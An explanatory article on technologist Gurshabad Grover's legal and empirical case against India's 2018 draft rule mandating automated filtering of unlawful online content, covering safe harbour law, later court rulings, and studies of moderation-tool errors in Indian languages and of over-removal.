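# Gurshabad Grover on mandatory automated content filtering in India

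## Who Grover is and what the 2018 draft rules proposed

Gurshabad Grover is an Indian technologist and legal researcher who opposes laws that compel online services to search for unlawful content with automated tools. He has written on the subject mostly in response to draft rules that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published on 24 December 2018. Rule 3(9) of the draft would have required every service that carries other people's content to proactively find and remove unlawful material. The ministry did not adopt the clause in that form. Narrower rules followed in 2021, and Grover and his co-authors judged their filtering provision somewhat less harshly.

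Grover has a degree in computer science and engineering, according to his contributor biography at The Leaflet, and worked as a legislative assistant to a member of parliament before joining the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation. At CIS he managed legal and technical research in the freedom of expression team, and his author page there lists *How India Censors The Web* (January 2020). He later studied internet censorship in South Asia as an Open Tech Fund fellow, according to his Lawfare biography. His own website also lists a period as interim head of the Global Digital Programme at ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. By May 2025 he had left that post and was co-leading research on technology, law and human rights at the Internet Research Lab and co-chairing the Public Interest Technology Group, according to a conference speaker page titled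 *Gurshabad Grover*.

### Section 79 and safe harbour

Section 2(1)(w) of India's Information Technology Act, 2000, defines "intermediary" very broadly, as any service that stores or carries other people's content. The definition covers telecom companies, internet providers, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces, cyber cafés and social networks.

Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, which is immunity from liability for what their users post or send. An intermediary keeps this immunity only if it does not initiate a transmission, choose its recipients or alter its contents, and observes due diligence, according to Sarkar, Grover and colleagues (2021) in *On the legality and constitutionality of the Information Technology (...) Rules, 2021*. It must also remove unlawful content once it has actual knowledge of it. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment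 in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, that duty has been triggered by an order from a court or the government, and no longer by a user's complaint, according to *Draft Information Technology [Intermediaries Guidelines (Amendment) Rules] 2018*, a review by PRS Legislative Research, an independent non-profit.

Suppose a man falsely writes on a social network that his former business partner stole from their firm. Under the law as it stood in 2018, he is liable for defamation, and section 79 does not protect him. While the post goes unnoticed, the network has safe harbour. If the partner asks the network to delete the post, it may do so under its own rules, but her request does not amount to actual knowledge, so the network keeps safe harbour even if it refuses. If she then gets a court order for removal, the network must comply promptly or lose safe harbour. Losing it would not in itself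 make the network liable, and she would still have to prove her case.

Due diligence is the vaguest of the conditions. Section 79(2)(c) requires that an intermediary "observes due diligence while discharging his duties under this Act" and follows any other guidelines the central government prescribes. Rule 3 of the guidelines the government issued in 2011 set out what due diligence meant, including a duty to publish terms of use that forbid certain kinds of content.

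Indian courts have disagreed on whether due diligence goes beyond the government's rules. *Intermediary liability and Safe Harbour* (Law and Other Things, 2020), by Grover and Anna Liz Thomas, collects rulings on both sides. In a case about Google, the Andhra Pradesh High Court asked whether the company had behaved as an ordinary prudent person would, which is a question of fact for each case. The Delhi High Court held in *Christian Louboutin v Nakul Bajaj* that due diligence is broader than the guidelines, but in a case about MySpace it treated Rule 3 as the full extent of due diligence. Grover and Thomas saw merit in the broader reading, partly because the section requires an intermediary to observe due diligence and "also" the guidelines, and "also" would be redundant if the two were the same duty.

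The 2018 draft kept the 2011 structure. Rule 3 of the ministry's text, *The Information Technology [Intermediaries Guidelines (Amendment) Rules] 2018* (2018), is headed "Due diligence to be observed by intermediary", and the filtering clause is one of the duties under that heading. A service that failed to filter would therefore have fallen short on due diligence and lost its safe harbour for users' content, but the draft did not make failing to filter a separate offence.

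### What the state may restrict

Article 19(1)(a) of India's Constitution guarantees freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to impose reasonable restrictions on that freedom by law, but only on these grounds: defamation, contempt of court, incitement to an offence, public order, decency or morality, the security of the state, India's sovereignty and integrity, or friendly relations with other countries.

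The state can restrict speech only on the listed grounds. PRS Legislative Research illustrated this with another clause of the same draft, which would have required intermediaries to forbid users from posting anything that threatens "public health or safety". The Supreme Court had already held that public safety is not a ground for restricting speech, so PRS concluded that the clause might violate the Constitution.

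Defamation is on the list, which is why a court can order the false accusation of theft removed from the network. Falsehood alone is not on the list, so a false story can be restricted only if it also does something else, such as defaming a person or inciting a crime.

### From false news to Rule 3(9)

In 2018 the government was worried about false news, particularly false news that led to violence. That July the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, debated a motion on "Misuse of Social Media platforms and spreading of fake News". The minister for law and information technology told the house that his ministry planned to revise the guidelines for intermediaries. He described platforms as a channel for "incorrect facts projected as news and designed to instigate people to commit crime", a phrase Grover quoted in his Hindustan Times article (2019). The draft appeared five months later,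 with an invitation for public comment.

The draft's other main duties were to help trace a message's originator, remove content within 24 hours of a court or government order, and answer government requests for information or assistance within 72 hours. Technology companies, civil society groups and research organisations objected to the draft, according to Mendiratta and Barata's entry in Stanford University's catalogue, *draft Information Technology [Intermediaries Guidelines (Amendment) Rules] 2018*.

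Nearly every phrase in Rule 3(9) raises a difficulty. Under the rule, every intermediary would have had to use "automated tools or appropriate mechanisms", subject to "appropriate controls", to search "proactively" for unlawful material and then either delete it or cut off "public access" to it.

The filtering clause applied to "the Intermediary", which meant every intermediary, regardless of size. The drafters did use a size threshold in Rule 3(7), which would have required services with more than five million users in India, and any others the government named, to incorporate a company there. Under the filtering clause, a small discussion forum would have had the same duty as Facebook. So would an internet provider or an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, although neither can read the encrypted traffic it carries, as Grover pointed out in the Hindustan Times. The words "public access"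 might have exempted private messages, but nothing else in the clause would have.

The draft also does not define "automated tools", and Grover and Thomas noted in their post for Law and Other Things that the phrase could cover quite different techniques. Keyword detection looks for particular words. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already judged unlawful, so it finds only copies. A classifier is a model that predicts whether new content belongs to a category such as hate speech. Read literally, the alternative of "appropriate mechanisms" might even have let a company use human reviewers. That would not have helped a large platform much, since "proactively" means searching without waiting for a complaint or an order, and no staff could read everything that millions of people post.

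The most serious gap concerns the target. Neither the draft nor the Act defines "unlawful". Grover, Hickok and colleagues (2019), in their *Response to the Draft of The Information Technology [Intermediary Guidelines (Amendment) Rules]*, found three possible meanings:

- It might cover only unlawful acts that relate to the Article 19(2) grounds. The drafters wrote that limit into Rule 3(8), on court and government orders, but left it out of Rule 3(9).
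- It might stretch to the content that intermediaries must forbid in their terms of use, a list that includes "disparaging" material and goes well past Article 19(2).
- It might mean anything contrary to any Indian law.

Grover and colleagues added that Indian law, strictly speaking, makes acts unlawful rather than content. Publishing or distributing a so-called banned book is an offence, and the authorities may seize copies, but no provision declares the text itself unlawful. A tool that scans text or images would have to work out from the content alone whether somebody had committed an unlawful act by posting it.

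The draft's only safeguard is the phrase "with appropriate controls", which it does not explain. It sets no procedure for removals and gives no right of appeal to the person whose post is removed.

Under this clause, the network in the earlier example could no longer wait for a court order. It would have to search its users' posts, identify the false accusation as unlawful before anyone complained, and remove it. It would need a way to tell a false accusation of theft from a true one. The text leaves unclear what would happen if the network's tool missed the post. Read literally, the clause requires companies to deploy tools, not to catch every unlawful post, but a cautious company would be unlikely to risk its immunity on that reading.

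Rule 3(9) also does not match the concern behind it, which was false news that incites violence. The rule extends to defamation, obscenity and perhaps much else, and Grover wrote that the draft went "much further than the stated intentions". Yet it does not cover false news that breaks no law. Grover and colleagues observed that the state could already act against unlawful false news through criminal provisions, including section 505 of the Indian Penal Code, and by ordering content blocked under section 69A of the Information Technology Act.

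### The texts and the position

Four texts carry Grover's argument, and he wrote only the first of them alone.

- The article in the Hindustan Times, of 24 January 2019, is a newspaper opinion piece that urges the government to reconsider the draft.
- The CIS submission, of 31 January 2019, is the formal reply to the ministry's call for comments. Grover wrote it with Elonnai Hickok, Arindrajit Basu, Akriti Bopanna and Torsha Sarkar. It goes through the draft rule by rule, with a recommendation on each.
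- The post on Law and Other Things, a legal blog, dates from 29 November 2020. Grover credits Anna Liz Thomas as co-author in his own list of publications. They were answering a paper in which T. Prashant Reddy had suggested that due diligence under section 79 could already include a duty to filter.
- The CIS note of 21 June 2021, by Torsha Sarkar, Grover, Raghav Ahooja, Pallavi Bedi and Divyank Katira, examines whether the 2021 Rules are constitutional and consistent with the Act, and recommends changes.

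The 2020 post ends with a disclosure that CIS had received research grants from Facebook and Google. The grants are relevant because both companies would have had to comply with Rule 3(9), but it is unclear whether the rule would have helped or hurt them. Grover and Thomas argued in the same post that compulsory filtering would give those two companies more power, and they called for the law to dismantle "unfair concentration of power in commercial interests". Their reasoning is mostly legal, so readers can check it against the statute and the judgments regardless of who funded the research.

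Grover argues that the state should not make intermediaries search for and remove unlawful content in general, because courts and government should decide what is unlawful and because platforms using error-prone tools will take down lawful speech. He and his CIS colleagues asked the ministry to delete Rule 3(9) entirely, and to leave each removal decision to a human moderator unless research showed that automation could do better. But in 2021 Sarkar and colleagues, including Grover, accepted that using automated detection against child sexual abuse material and depictions of sexual violence "can be a justifiable aim", provided that companies do not do this alone and without oversight. They called that year's narrower filtering rule "perhaps an improvement".

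## The legal argument against compulsory filtering

Grover and his co-authors raised four legal objections to draft Rule 3(9). It was too vague, it left companies to make legal judgments that belong to the courts and the government, it let the state censor by proxy, and the ministry had no power to make it. Parliament could fix the last problem by amending the Act, but the other three objections would mostly also apply to a statute.

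### Vagueness

In *Kartar Singh v. State of Punjab*, the Supreme Court held that a law is void for vagueness if it does not clearly define what it prohibits. Grover and colleagues applied that test to the filtering clause:

1. A law that does not clearly define its prohibitions is void.
2. Rule 3(9) would make companies remove "unlawful" content, which neither the draft nor the Act defines.
3. So Rule 3(9) is void.

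In 2013 a parliamentary committee gave the ministry some warning of this. It reviewed the earlier guidelines and asked for definitions of their undefined terms, so that delegated rules would not create new categories of offence.

The government's best answer is that a court could read the clause down, keeping it but giving it a narrower meaning that the Constitution allows. The Supreme Court did this in *Shreya Singhal*. The petitioners objected that "unlawful" in section 79(3)(b) went beyond Article 19(2), and the Court confined the word to acts within that Article. Grover himself wrote in the Hindustan Times that a conservative reader would presume the same limit in Rule 3(9).

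Reading down would settle which laws count, but a company would still have to recognise a breach of them. The submission's example of banned books illustrates the difficulty. A publisher who reissues a chapter of such a book may commit an offence, while a critic who quotes a page to attack it may not, yet a tool that matches text would find the same words in both. This objection is much weaker for child sexual abuse material, because storing or circulating the file is usually the offence itself.

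### Private judgment

The second objection rests on what the Supreme Court said about actual knowledge in *Shreya Singhal*:

1. Section 79(3)(b) requires an intermediary to remove unlawful content once it has actual knowledge of it.
2. Only an official order gives it that knowledge.
3. A filter's finding is not an official order.
4. So the law cannot require an intermediary to remove content because a filter has flagged it.

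One of the Court's reasons, which Grover quoted in the Hindustan Times, was that the provision would otherwise make an intermediary apply "its own mind to whether information should or should not be blocked". Software does not avoid this problem, because the company still chooses the tool and decides how sure to be before removing a post. Grover and Thomas said in their post for Law and Other Things that the objection holds whether or not a person checks the tool's findings.

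Grover's texts differ on which orders give a platform actual knowledge. His newspaper article accepts an order from a court or the government. The CIS submission, dated a week later, accepts only a court order, and therefore objects to another clause of the draft that would have let government agencies notify companies directly. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, by Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan, says that the Court took actual knowledge to mean a court order, but in the same passage says that a platform loses safe harbour only after ignoring a court or government order. The difference matters a great deal for government takedown notices but not for filtering, because a filter's finding is neither a court order nor a government order.

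A more serious difficulty is that *Shreya Singhal* interpreted the knowledge condition in section 79(3)(b), whereas the ministry placed Rule 3(9) under due diligence, a separate condition in section 79(2)(c). The government could say, correctly as a formal matter, that the clause does not redefine knowledge and only requires companies to take care before anyone has it. But if due diligence can include finding and removing all unlawful content, the knowledge condition would have almost no effect, because a company could lose its immunity over a post that no court or official had ever mentioned. The precedent is therefore strong but not conclusive authority against the clause.

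Safe harbour protects intermediaries because they do not control what users say. Grover asked whether a service that must monitor everything for illegality still differs from one that actively controls its content.

### Censorship by proxy

Seth Kreimer, a constitutional law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the phrase "censorship by proxy" for the state's use of intermediaries to restrict speech. Grover and colleagues' version of the argument comes to this:

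1. The state may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids it to do directly.
2. It may not remove people's speech without a proper decision that the speech falls within Article 19(2).
3. Rule 3(9) would have companies remove speech without any such decision.
4. So the rule is unconstitutional.

The argument applies to removing content without the decision that would normally come first. It does not rule out the state acting through companies in other cases, as a court does when it orders a network to delete a defamatory post.

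The legal argument also concerns remedies. Suppose the accusation of theft in the earlier example is true, and the network's filter deletes it anyway. If a government department had ordered the deletion, the man who wrote the post could file a writ petition against the state for violating his fundamental rights. He has no clear constitutional claim against the network, because Indian courts have not settled how far those rights bind private companies. He could still ask a court to strike down the rule requiring the filter, but that is a far larger case than one about a single post.

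In practice, the rule works much like a command, because few companies would risk losing safe harbour for a stranger's post. A defender of the rule could reply that it compels nobody, since a company that dislikes the conditions can give up the benefit of safe harbour and defend itself in court like any other defendant. Kakkar and colleagues lend this reply some support, as they found no case in which an Indian court had finally held a platform liable for unlawful content from its users. But they also point out that a platform without immunity risks both civil and criminal liability, and that Indian law contains a wide range of speech offences.

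International standards support Grover's argument. Barata, in *Submission Regarding the Draft IT Intermediaries Guidelines Proposed in India*, cites a 2018 report in which the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression urged states not to require proactive monitoring or filtering. The rapporteur considered such laws inconsistent with privacy and likely to amount to censorship before publication. Barata concluded that the law should not mandate automated tools for this purpose, but should include safeguards for companies that use them voluntarily. The report does not bind Indian courts, but it draws on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which India has ratified.

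Grover and Thomas went further and wrote that compulsory filtering would "undoubtedly" do much more harm to free expression than the older system of takedown notices. Legal reasoning cannot establish this, because it can show whether a mandate is valid and why a company might remove too much, but not how much lawful speech would disappear. Their evidence was Rishabh Dara's test of takedown notices, which measured how companies responded to complaints, not how filters perform. The CIS submission says that courts should consider a restriction's "practical results" when deciding whether it is reasonable, so the amount of lawful speech lost matters to the legal argument too.

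### Excess of power

The last objection is that a ministry cannot use rules to make filtering compulsory, even if filtering is a good idea. Parliament makes Acts, and a ministry makes rules under them. In *State of Karnataka v. Ganesh Kamath*, the Supreme Court held that a power to make rules does not allow a rule that "travels beyond the scope of the enabling Act" or contradicts it. Section 79 does not mention a duty to search. Grover and colleagues concluded that only new legislation, debated in Parliament, could create one.

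They overstate part of this. They wrote that the draft's new duties "do not pertain directly to the hosting of information", but a duty to remove hosted content does. The Act also lets the government prescribe guidelines, so some new duties must be permissible. The better version of the objection is that a general duty to search contradicts the Act, because section 79 ties removal to knowledge of the content. Whether a court accepted this would depend on what "due diligence" means. If the term already included a duty to filter, the ministry would only have been making that duty explicit.

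### Reddy's case for a duty to filter

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2019 paper in the NLUD Journal of Legal Studies, T. Prashant Reddy suggested that due diligence might oblige intermediaries to filter proactively. By Grover and Thomas's account, he reasoned that due diligence is a duty separate from following the government's guidelines, on two grounds. First, section 79(2)(c) joins the two duties with "and". Second, when the 2008 amendments gave the section its present form, Parliament kept the words "due diligence" because a standing committee insisted on them. The committee linked those words to a need to block and eliminate objectionable content by technical means.

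This is a serious argument. It answers the excess-of-power objection, because the duty would come from Parliament. It also fits the rulings that judge an intermediary by what a prudent person would do. A large platform seems imprudent if it already has a reliable tool for detecting copies of a known illegal video but leaves it switched off.

Grover and Thomas granted that the duty may well be separate, so they addressed what it requires. They wrote that the committee wanted due diligence restored as a condition for online marketplaces and auction sites, and that its remarks on technical blocking were about those businesses. Nothing in the history suggested that anyone had considered requiring every intermediary to filter content. They also noted that the committee called due diligence an "enabling provision", which suggests that the provision was mainly meant to let the government make guidelines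 on the subject.

The reply refutes the broad version of Reddy's claim but not a narrower one. If the committee did want marketplaces to filter, the history supports a filtering duty for them, and only the constitutional objections remain against it. Parliament also did not confine due diligence to marketplaces in the text it passed. Grover and Thomas also argued that a blanket filtering duty does not suit a standard that courts apply case by case. That is fair, but a court might still find that a particular platform should have filtered a particular kind of file.

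They proposed two other meanings for due diligence:

- Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company regularly checks how its work affects people's rights and acts on what it finds. Its responsibilities vary with its size and the severity of the risks.
- Alternatively, due diligence could mean safeguards in the takedown process, as the organisation ARTICLE 19 has suggested, so that companies explain their decisions and users can challenge them.

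Either would probably be better policy than a general filter. As readings of the 2008 text, though, they have less support than Reddy's, because the committee discussed blocking content but, by Grover and Thomas's own account, did not mention human rights assessments or appeals.

### The X Corp judgment

On 24 September 2025, the Karnataka High Court took a much broader view of the government's power to make rules than Grover and his colleagues had. X Corp, which owns X (formerly Twitter), had challenged Sahyog, a government portal that sends takedown notices to intermediaries. The company argued that officials could order blocking only under section 69A of the Act, which has procedural safeguards, and not under section 79(3)(b). Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition and, according to the legal publisher SCC Online, held that the portal was a facilitation mechanism and not an instrument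 of censorship.

The judge also upheld Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 Rules, which the government uses together with section 79(3)(b) to issue the notices. Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey report in *Due Diligence over Due Process* that he found the rule a valid due-diligence obligation and rejected arguments that it was vague and beyond the ministry's powers. Those arguments closely resemble two of Grover's objections.

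X had relied on *Shreya Singhal*. Bose (2025) reports in *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* that the court cautioned against leaning too heavily on that judgment and on American precedents. In *Shreya Singhal*, however, the Supreme Court had also read down section 79 itself, and a ministry cannot change the meaning of an Act by issuing new rules under it. The 2021 Rules therefore do not displace that reading of section 79, even if the judgment's ruling on the earlier rules need not govern them. In *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*, a columnist for The Leaflet accused the judge of "paying lip service to Article 19's limits".

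The judgment weakens the case against filtering less than it first appears to. A Sahyog notice identifies a specific item that an official has already judged unlawful, so the company does not have to search for it. The ruling contradicts the CIS submission's view that only a court order can require removal, but it is compatible with Grover's newspaper article, which accepted government orders too.

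The ruling is also not final. X and DigiPub News India Foundation both appealed to a larger bench of the same court. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed both appeals and two related cases in the Bombay High Court while it considered the government's request to transfer all four to the Supreme Court, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). The Bombay High Court has since adjourned its two cases indefinitely. Separately, seventeen petitions against the 2021 Rules were pending in the Delhi High Court in October 2025, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025).

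### Detection ordered by the Supreme Court

While those cases are pending, the Supreme Court has ordered measures to detect child sexual abuse material. In 2024, in *Just Rights for Children Alliance v. S. Harish*, it held that an intermediary cannot claim safe harbour unless it exercises due diligence and complies with the reporting duties in India's child protection statute. It said due diligence includes removing such material and immediately reporting it to the police. The ruling supports the view that due diligence extends beyond the government's guidelines, a point on which Reddy largely agreed with Grover and Thomas.

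The Court went further on 15 October 2026. It told the government to create a national database of such material so that platforms could remove it, and gave social media companies directions on detection and removal, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Directs Union To Create National Database On Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026). The order, the Supreme Court of India's *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), covers lists of file hashes and web addresses, notice to users, grievance procedures and safeguards for the database. It treats material of known and unknown origin differently. Yadav reported in *Children too have fundamental right to access internet* that the judges counted intermediaries that fail to detect and remove the material among the wrongdoers.

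Grover's objections have much less force against a scheme of this kind. The category is far narrower than "unlawful content", and the duty comes from the Supreme Court instead of a ministry. If a public authority decides what goes on the list, a company that matches files against it makes no legal judgment, and a user whose lawful picture is listed can challenge that authority. New material is harder to handle because it is not yet on any list, so somebody must judge it. Such a scheme would not help a platform decide whether an accusation of theft is defamatory.

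The judges also wrote of a need to "rethink and move beyond" section 79 when companies persistently fail to comply, and they considered heavy fines. The page keywords of the news report *Supreme Court calls internet access a fundamental right for children* (Fathima and Chandrashekar, 2026) list a further hearing on 10 December 2026.

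## Evidence on accuracy, over-removal and accountability

Grover offered little evidence in 2019 of how much lawful speech a filter would remove. He gave two examples in the Hindustan Times. Tumblr, a blogging platform, had flagged its own samples of permitted nudity as pornography, and YouTube had issued five copyright notices against a video of randomly generated white noise. Choudhary and Sugathan (2020), two legal directors of the Software Freedom Law Centre, later added an Indian example in *From India to US, Forcing Proactive Policing of Online Content Is Censorship*. An automated system had taken down users' videos of a temple festival in Kerala for infringing the copyright in a film that featured percussion music from the same festival.

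Such cases show that errors happen, some of them absurd, but not how often, because correct removals do not make the news. From his two cases, Grover concluded only that tools that fail at a narrow task will do worse at identifying defamation or incitement. Whether that follows depends on how the tools work.

### What the tools can detect

Hash matching finds only copies of files already on a list, so its errors come mostly from wrong entries on that list or from treating every copy as unlawful, however the uploader uses it. In the Kerala case, the match may well have been correct, and the mistake was treating it as an infringement. Choudhary and Sugathan also cite a 2017 study by Evan Engstrom and Nick Feamster, which found that copyright filters handle a narrow range of file types and that basic changes to a file defeat them.

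Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, rather than giving it a list, and it then scores each new post. The platform removes posts that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold removes more unlawful posts but also more lawful ones.

Defamation and incitement are hard for a classifier to identify because the deciding facts are often outside the post. An accusation of theft reads the same whether it is true or false, and "Burn it down" may be a joke between friends or an instruction to a crowd outside a building. A better model can process the rest of the conversation, but it still lacks the evidence a court would consider. This part of Grover's argument has held up best because it does not depend on the quality of software in 2019.

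Grover and colleagues were less convincing when they ranked types of content by how hard they are to filter. They thought filtering might be simpler for pornography, harder for child sexual abuse material and "vastly more difficult" for fake content. But hash matching makes known abuse files one of the easier targets. Elsewhere in the submission, they wrote that automated tools had reportedly helped against terrorist content and spam but not against hate speech or adult content, which seems to conflict with ranking pornography as the simplest.

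Neither hash matching nor a classifier can work on the servers of an end-to-end encrypted service, because the sender's phone encrypts each message with a key that only the users' devices hold. Grover and colleagues called proactive removal "technically impossible" for such services. This is true of the services as currently designed, but a messaging company could have the phone check each file before encrypting it. That would put a search tool on every user's device, and they did warn in their submission that compliance would mean overhauling security protocols. An internet provider could not check files this way, because it controls neither the phone nor the website at the other end.

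### Indian languages

Grover and colleagues also expected classifiers to mislabel Indian speech. They argued that companies would probably use ready-made training data, and that many language systems had been trained on leading Western newspapers, whose English may not reflect how people elsewhere speak. Indian users often write Hindi or Tamil in Latin letters and switch to English within a sentence, which linguists call code-mixing.

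Suitable data is now less scarce than the submission implied. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language resources, lists hate-speech datasets in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Assamese and Telugu, and others on caste and elections. One Hindi-English dataset dates from 2018, before Grover and his colleagues wrote the submission.

The Washington-based Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) found that social media companies have been slow to adopt automated tools for Tamil despite advances in research. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on harmful content in Tamil and three other languages. They concluded that techniques designed mainly for English lead to critical errors in all four languages, and that companies make the problem worse by limiting researchers' access to data.

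Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, likewise say that most large safety datasets are based on Western norms and English. They trained a safety model for ten Indian languages, and in one test it refused none of the harmless but sensitive prompts. But much of their training data consists of English chatbot prompts that they machine-translated, not social media posts.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) provides the most useful error rates. The researchers generated Tamil-English and Tamil versions of 3,017 English test examples, each labelled hateful or not. A detector then allowed each version, flagged it or sent it to human review. The researchers set the thresholds on English text and left them unchanged. Their main detector was mBERT, a multilingual model they had trained on English examples, and they also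 tried MetaHateBERT, a ready-made hate-speech detector.

| Detector and language | Non-hateful posts wrongly flagged | Hateful posts wrongly allowed | All posts sent to human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 6.9% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| mBERT, Tamil-English | 10.4% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| mBERT, Tamil | 6.0% | 0.9% | 63.7% |
| MetaHateBERT, English | 2.9% | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| MetaHateBERT, Tamil-English | 43.6% | 1.4% | 44.3% |

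Both detectors missed less hate but flagged more harmless speech when the text was code-mixed. In one case the main detector allowed the English sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged the Tamil-English version. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they often rely on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and that all five miss too much hate that avoids such words.

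The Tamil-English figures come from small, older models and machine-generated text. The examples also concern identity groups, which makes them harder to classify than most posts. The figures are therefore a poor guide to error rates across a whole platform, but comparing versions of the same sentence gives good evidence that a tool tuned on English treats code-mixed speech more harshly.

Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, each mixed with English and written in Latin letters. Most scored below 50% at detecting toxic text. The strongest model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 68.7% across seven tasks in English and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed text. Models generally did best in Hindi and worst in Gujarati.

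The toxicity result may be unreliable. Guessing would get about half the answers right on a balanced two-way test, so the scores below 50% probably include answers in the wrong format. Three models also have identical scores in every column of the main results, which suggests an error.

Two further studies tested models on Hindi-English text. In *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (2025), models trained for the task scored about 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1 on hate speech, while a general model with 70 billion parameters, given only a prompt, scored 0.52 to 0.57. In *Small Wins Big* (2026), which covers sarcasm, the best model without special training caught most sarcastic sentences but also labelled many sincere ones as sarcastic.

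The 2019 claim that tools handle Indian speech badly still holds in the published tests, although the explanation from Western newspapers is now too simple. Companies' own systems may do better. Meta (2026) says that its newer AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, but it gives no error rate for Hindi or Tamil. None of these researchers tested whether a tool could separate lawful from unlawful posts under Indian law. They measured hate, toxicity or sarcasm, and a hateful post may still be lawful under Article 19(2).

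### Why low error rates can still mean many wrong removals

Most of a tool's removals can be mistakes even when its error rate is low, because unlawful posts are rare. Suppose (the numbers are illustrative, not Grover's) that 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts are unlawful, and that a tool catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 950 unlawful posts and 19,980 lawful ones, so more than 95% of its removals are mistakes. If the false-flag rate falls to 0.1%, it wrongly removes 999 posts, still slightly more than the 950 it removes correctly.

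Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a percentage of everything posted, so it does not show what share of removals were wrong. For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million. Meta was also mostly enforcing its own rules, and a company that stood to lose safe harbour over missed posts might well choose a lower threshold for removal.

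### Dara's test of takedown notices

The main Indian evidence that legal risk leads companies to remove too much is a field test that Rishabh Dara carried out at CIS on a Google fellowship. The 2011 rules then allowed an affected person to complain directly to an intermediary, which had 36 hours to act. Dara sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies, whose names he withheld, and six of them removed more than they should have (Dara 2011, *Intermediary Liability in India*).

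Three of the six ran search services. Dara complained to each about the same three gambling-related websites, giving only their home pages and describing no injury. All three services removed the sites entirely, although each site had more than 2,000 pages and one only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. One company replied that the rules did not apply to search engines but still removed the sites.

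The other three were news sites. One received a complaint about one comment on the movement for a separate Telangana state and deleted all 15 comments under the article. Another deleted eight comments on a proposal to legalise gambling after Dara complained about one, but refused to remove its own article on the subject, which it defended as lawful. The third deleted the two comments he had named, one of which he had written himself.

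Only a shopping site refused outright. Dara had complained that a brand of nappies harmed minors because prolonged wetness causes rashes. The site called the complaint frivolous and threatened to sue him. Dara concluded that companies save their legal effort for content that matters to them commercially. The news site fits this conclusion well, since it defended its article but not its readers' comments.

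Seven companies, chosen on criteria that Dara kept private, are too few to establish a general rate. The figure of "six of seven" may also overstate the result, because he noted that one search service might have been using another's search engine, in which case the six removals would reflect only five decisions. A flawed notice can also concern unlawful content, and Dara accepted that two of the gambling sites might have broken the law.

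The study did not involve a filter, so it supports Grover and Thomas's claim about filtering only by analogy. In their post for Law and Other Things, they called takedown notices an "even lower bar" than filtering. Companies have the same incentive in both systems, because they risk liability for what they leave up and very little for what they take down. A filter's flag may put less pressure on a company to remove a post, since it doesn't come from someone who might sue over that post, as a notice does. But a filter produces far more flags than complainants do, which leaves less time to consider each one.

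As a second illustration, also not Grover's, suppose wrongly removing a post costs a platform 1 unit and wrongly keeping one costs 100. If the chance that a post is unlawful is *p*, the expected cost of keeping it is 100*p* and the expected cost of removing it is 1 − *p*. Removal is cheaper whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%, so the platform has an incentive to remove even posts that are very likely lawful.

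With the 2% false-flag rate in the earlier illustration, a flagged post has about a 4.5% chance of being unlawful. A platform that had to decide without a closer look would remove every flagged post, knowing that about 95% were lawful. It would do the same whenever leaving up an unlawful post was more than about 21 times as bad for it as removing a lawful one. A more accurate tool would reduce the damage, and so would changing the platform's incentives, for example by penalising wrongful removals.

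### Reasons, appeals and human review

Grover and colleagues accepted that human moderators are biased too, but argued that people can compel a human decision-maker to explain a decision and then test the explanation, which they cannot do with an opaque tool. They also wanted to know how a company had developed its tool, how its moderators responded to the results and how a user could appeal. Since the draft required neither notice nor an appeal, the man whose true accusation of theft was removed might never learn why.

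This objection is strongest for classifiers. With hash matching, a company can trace a match to a list entry that somebody added. Some newer classifiers give partial reasons. The model that Bramhecha and colleagues trained outputs a category of harm along with its decision, but the category does not explain why a particular post belongs in it.

Human decisions in Dara's study were hardly more open. Two of the news sites never replied to him. The owner of one delisted website told him that the search engine had given no warning, no reasons and no chance to respond. Much of the accountability problem therefore comes from missing procedures, which a law can require whether a person or a program decides. Dara proposed that hosts ask the author of a disputed post whether they would defend it in court, and keep the post up if they said yes.

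In the CIS submission, Grover and colleagues proposed using human moderators, at least until research shows that automation can be "more accurate and equitable". They admitted that human review might not keep pace with social media and might also be inaccurate, but hoped that clear notices and a robust system for restoring posts would make up for this.

The speed problem they admit is serious. In the first illustration, the tool flags 20,930 of every million posts, and a moderator who spent one minute on each flagged post would need about 350 hours to review them. When Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues sent every low-confidence case to a person, wrongful flags on Tamil-English text fell from 10.4% to 3.2%, but the share of posts needing review rose from 29.7% to 41.7%. Human review also doesn't change the company's incentives, and Dara's results suggest that people, too, remove lawful speech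 when they face legal risk.

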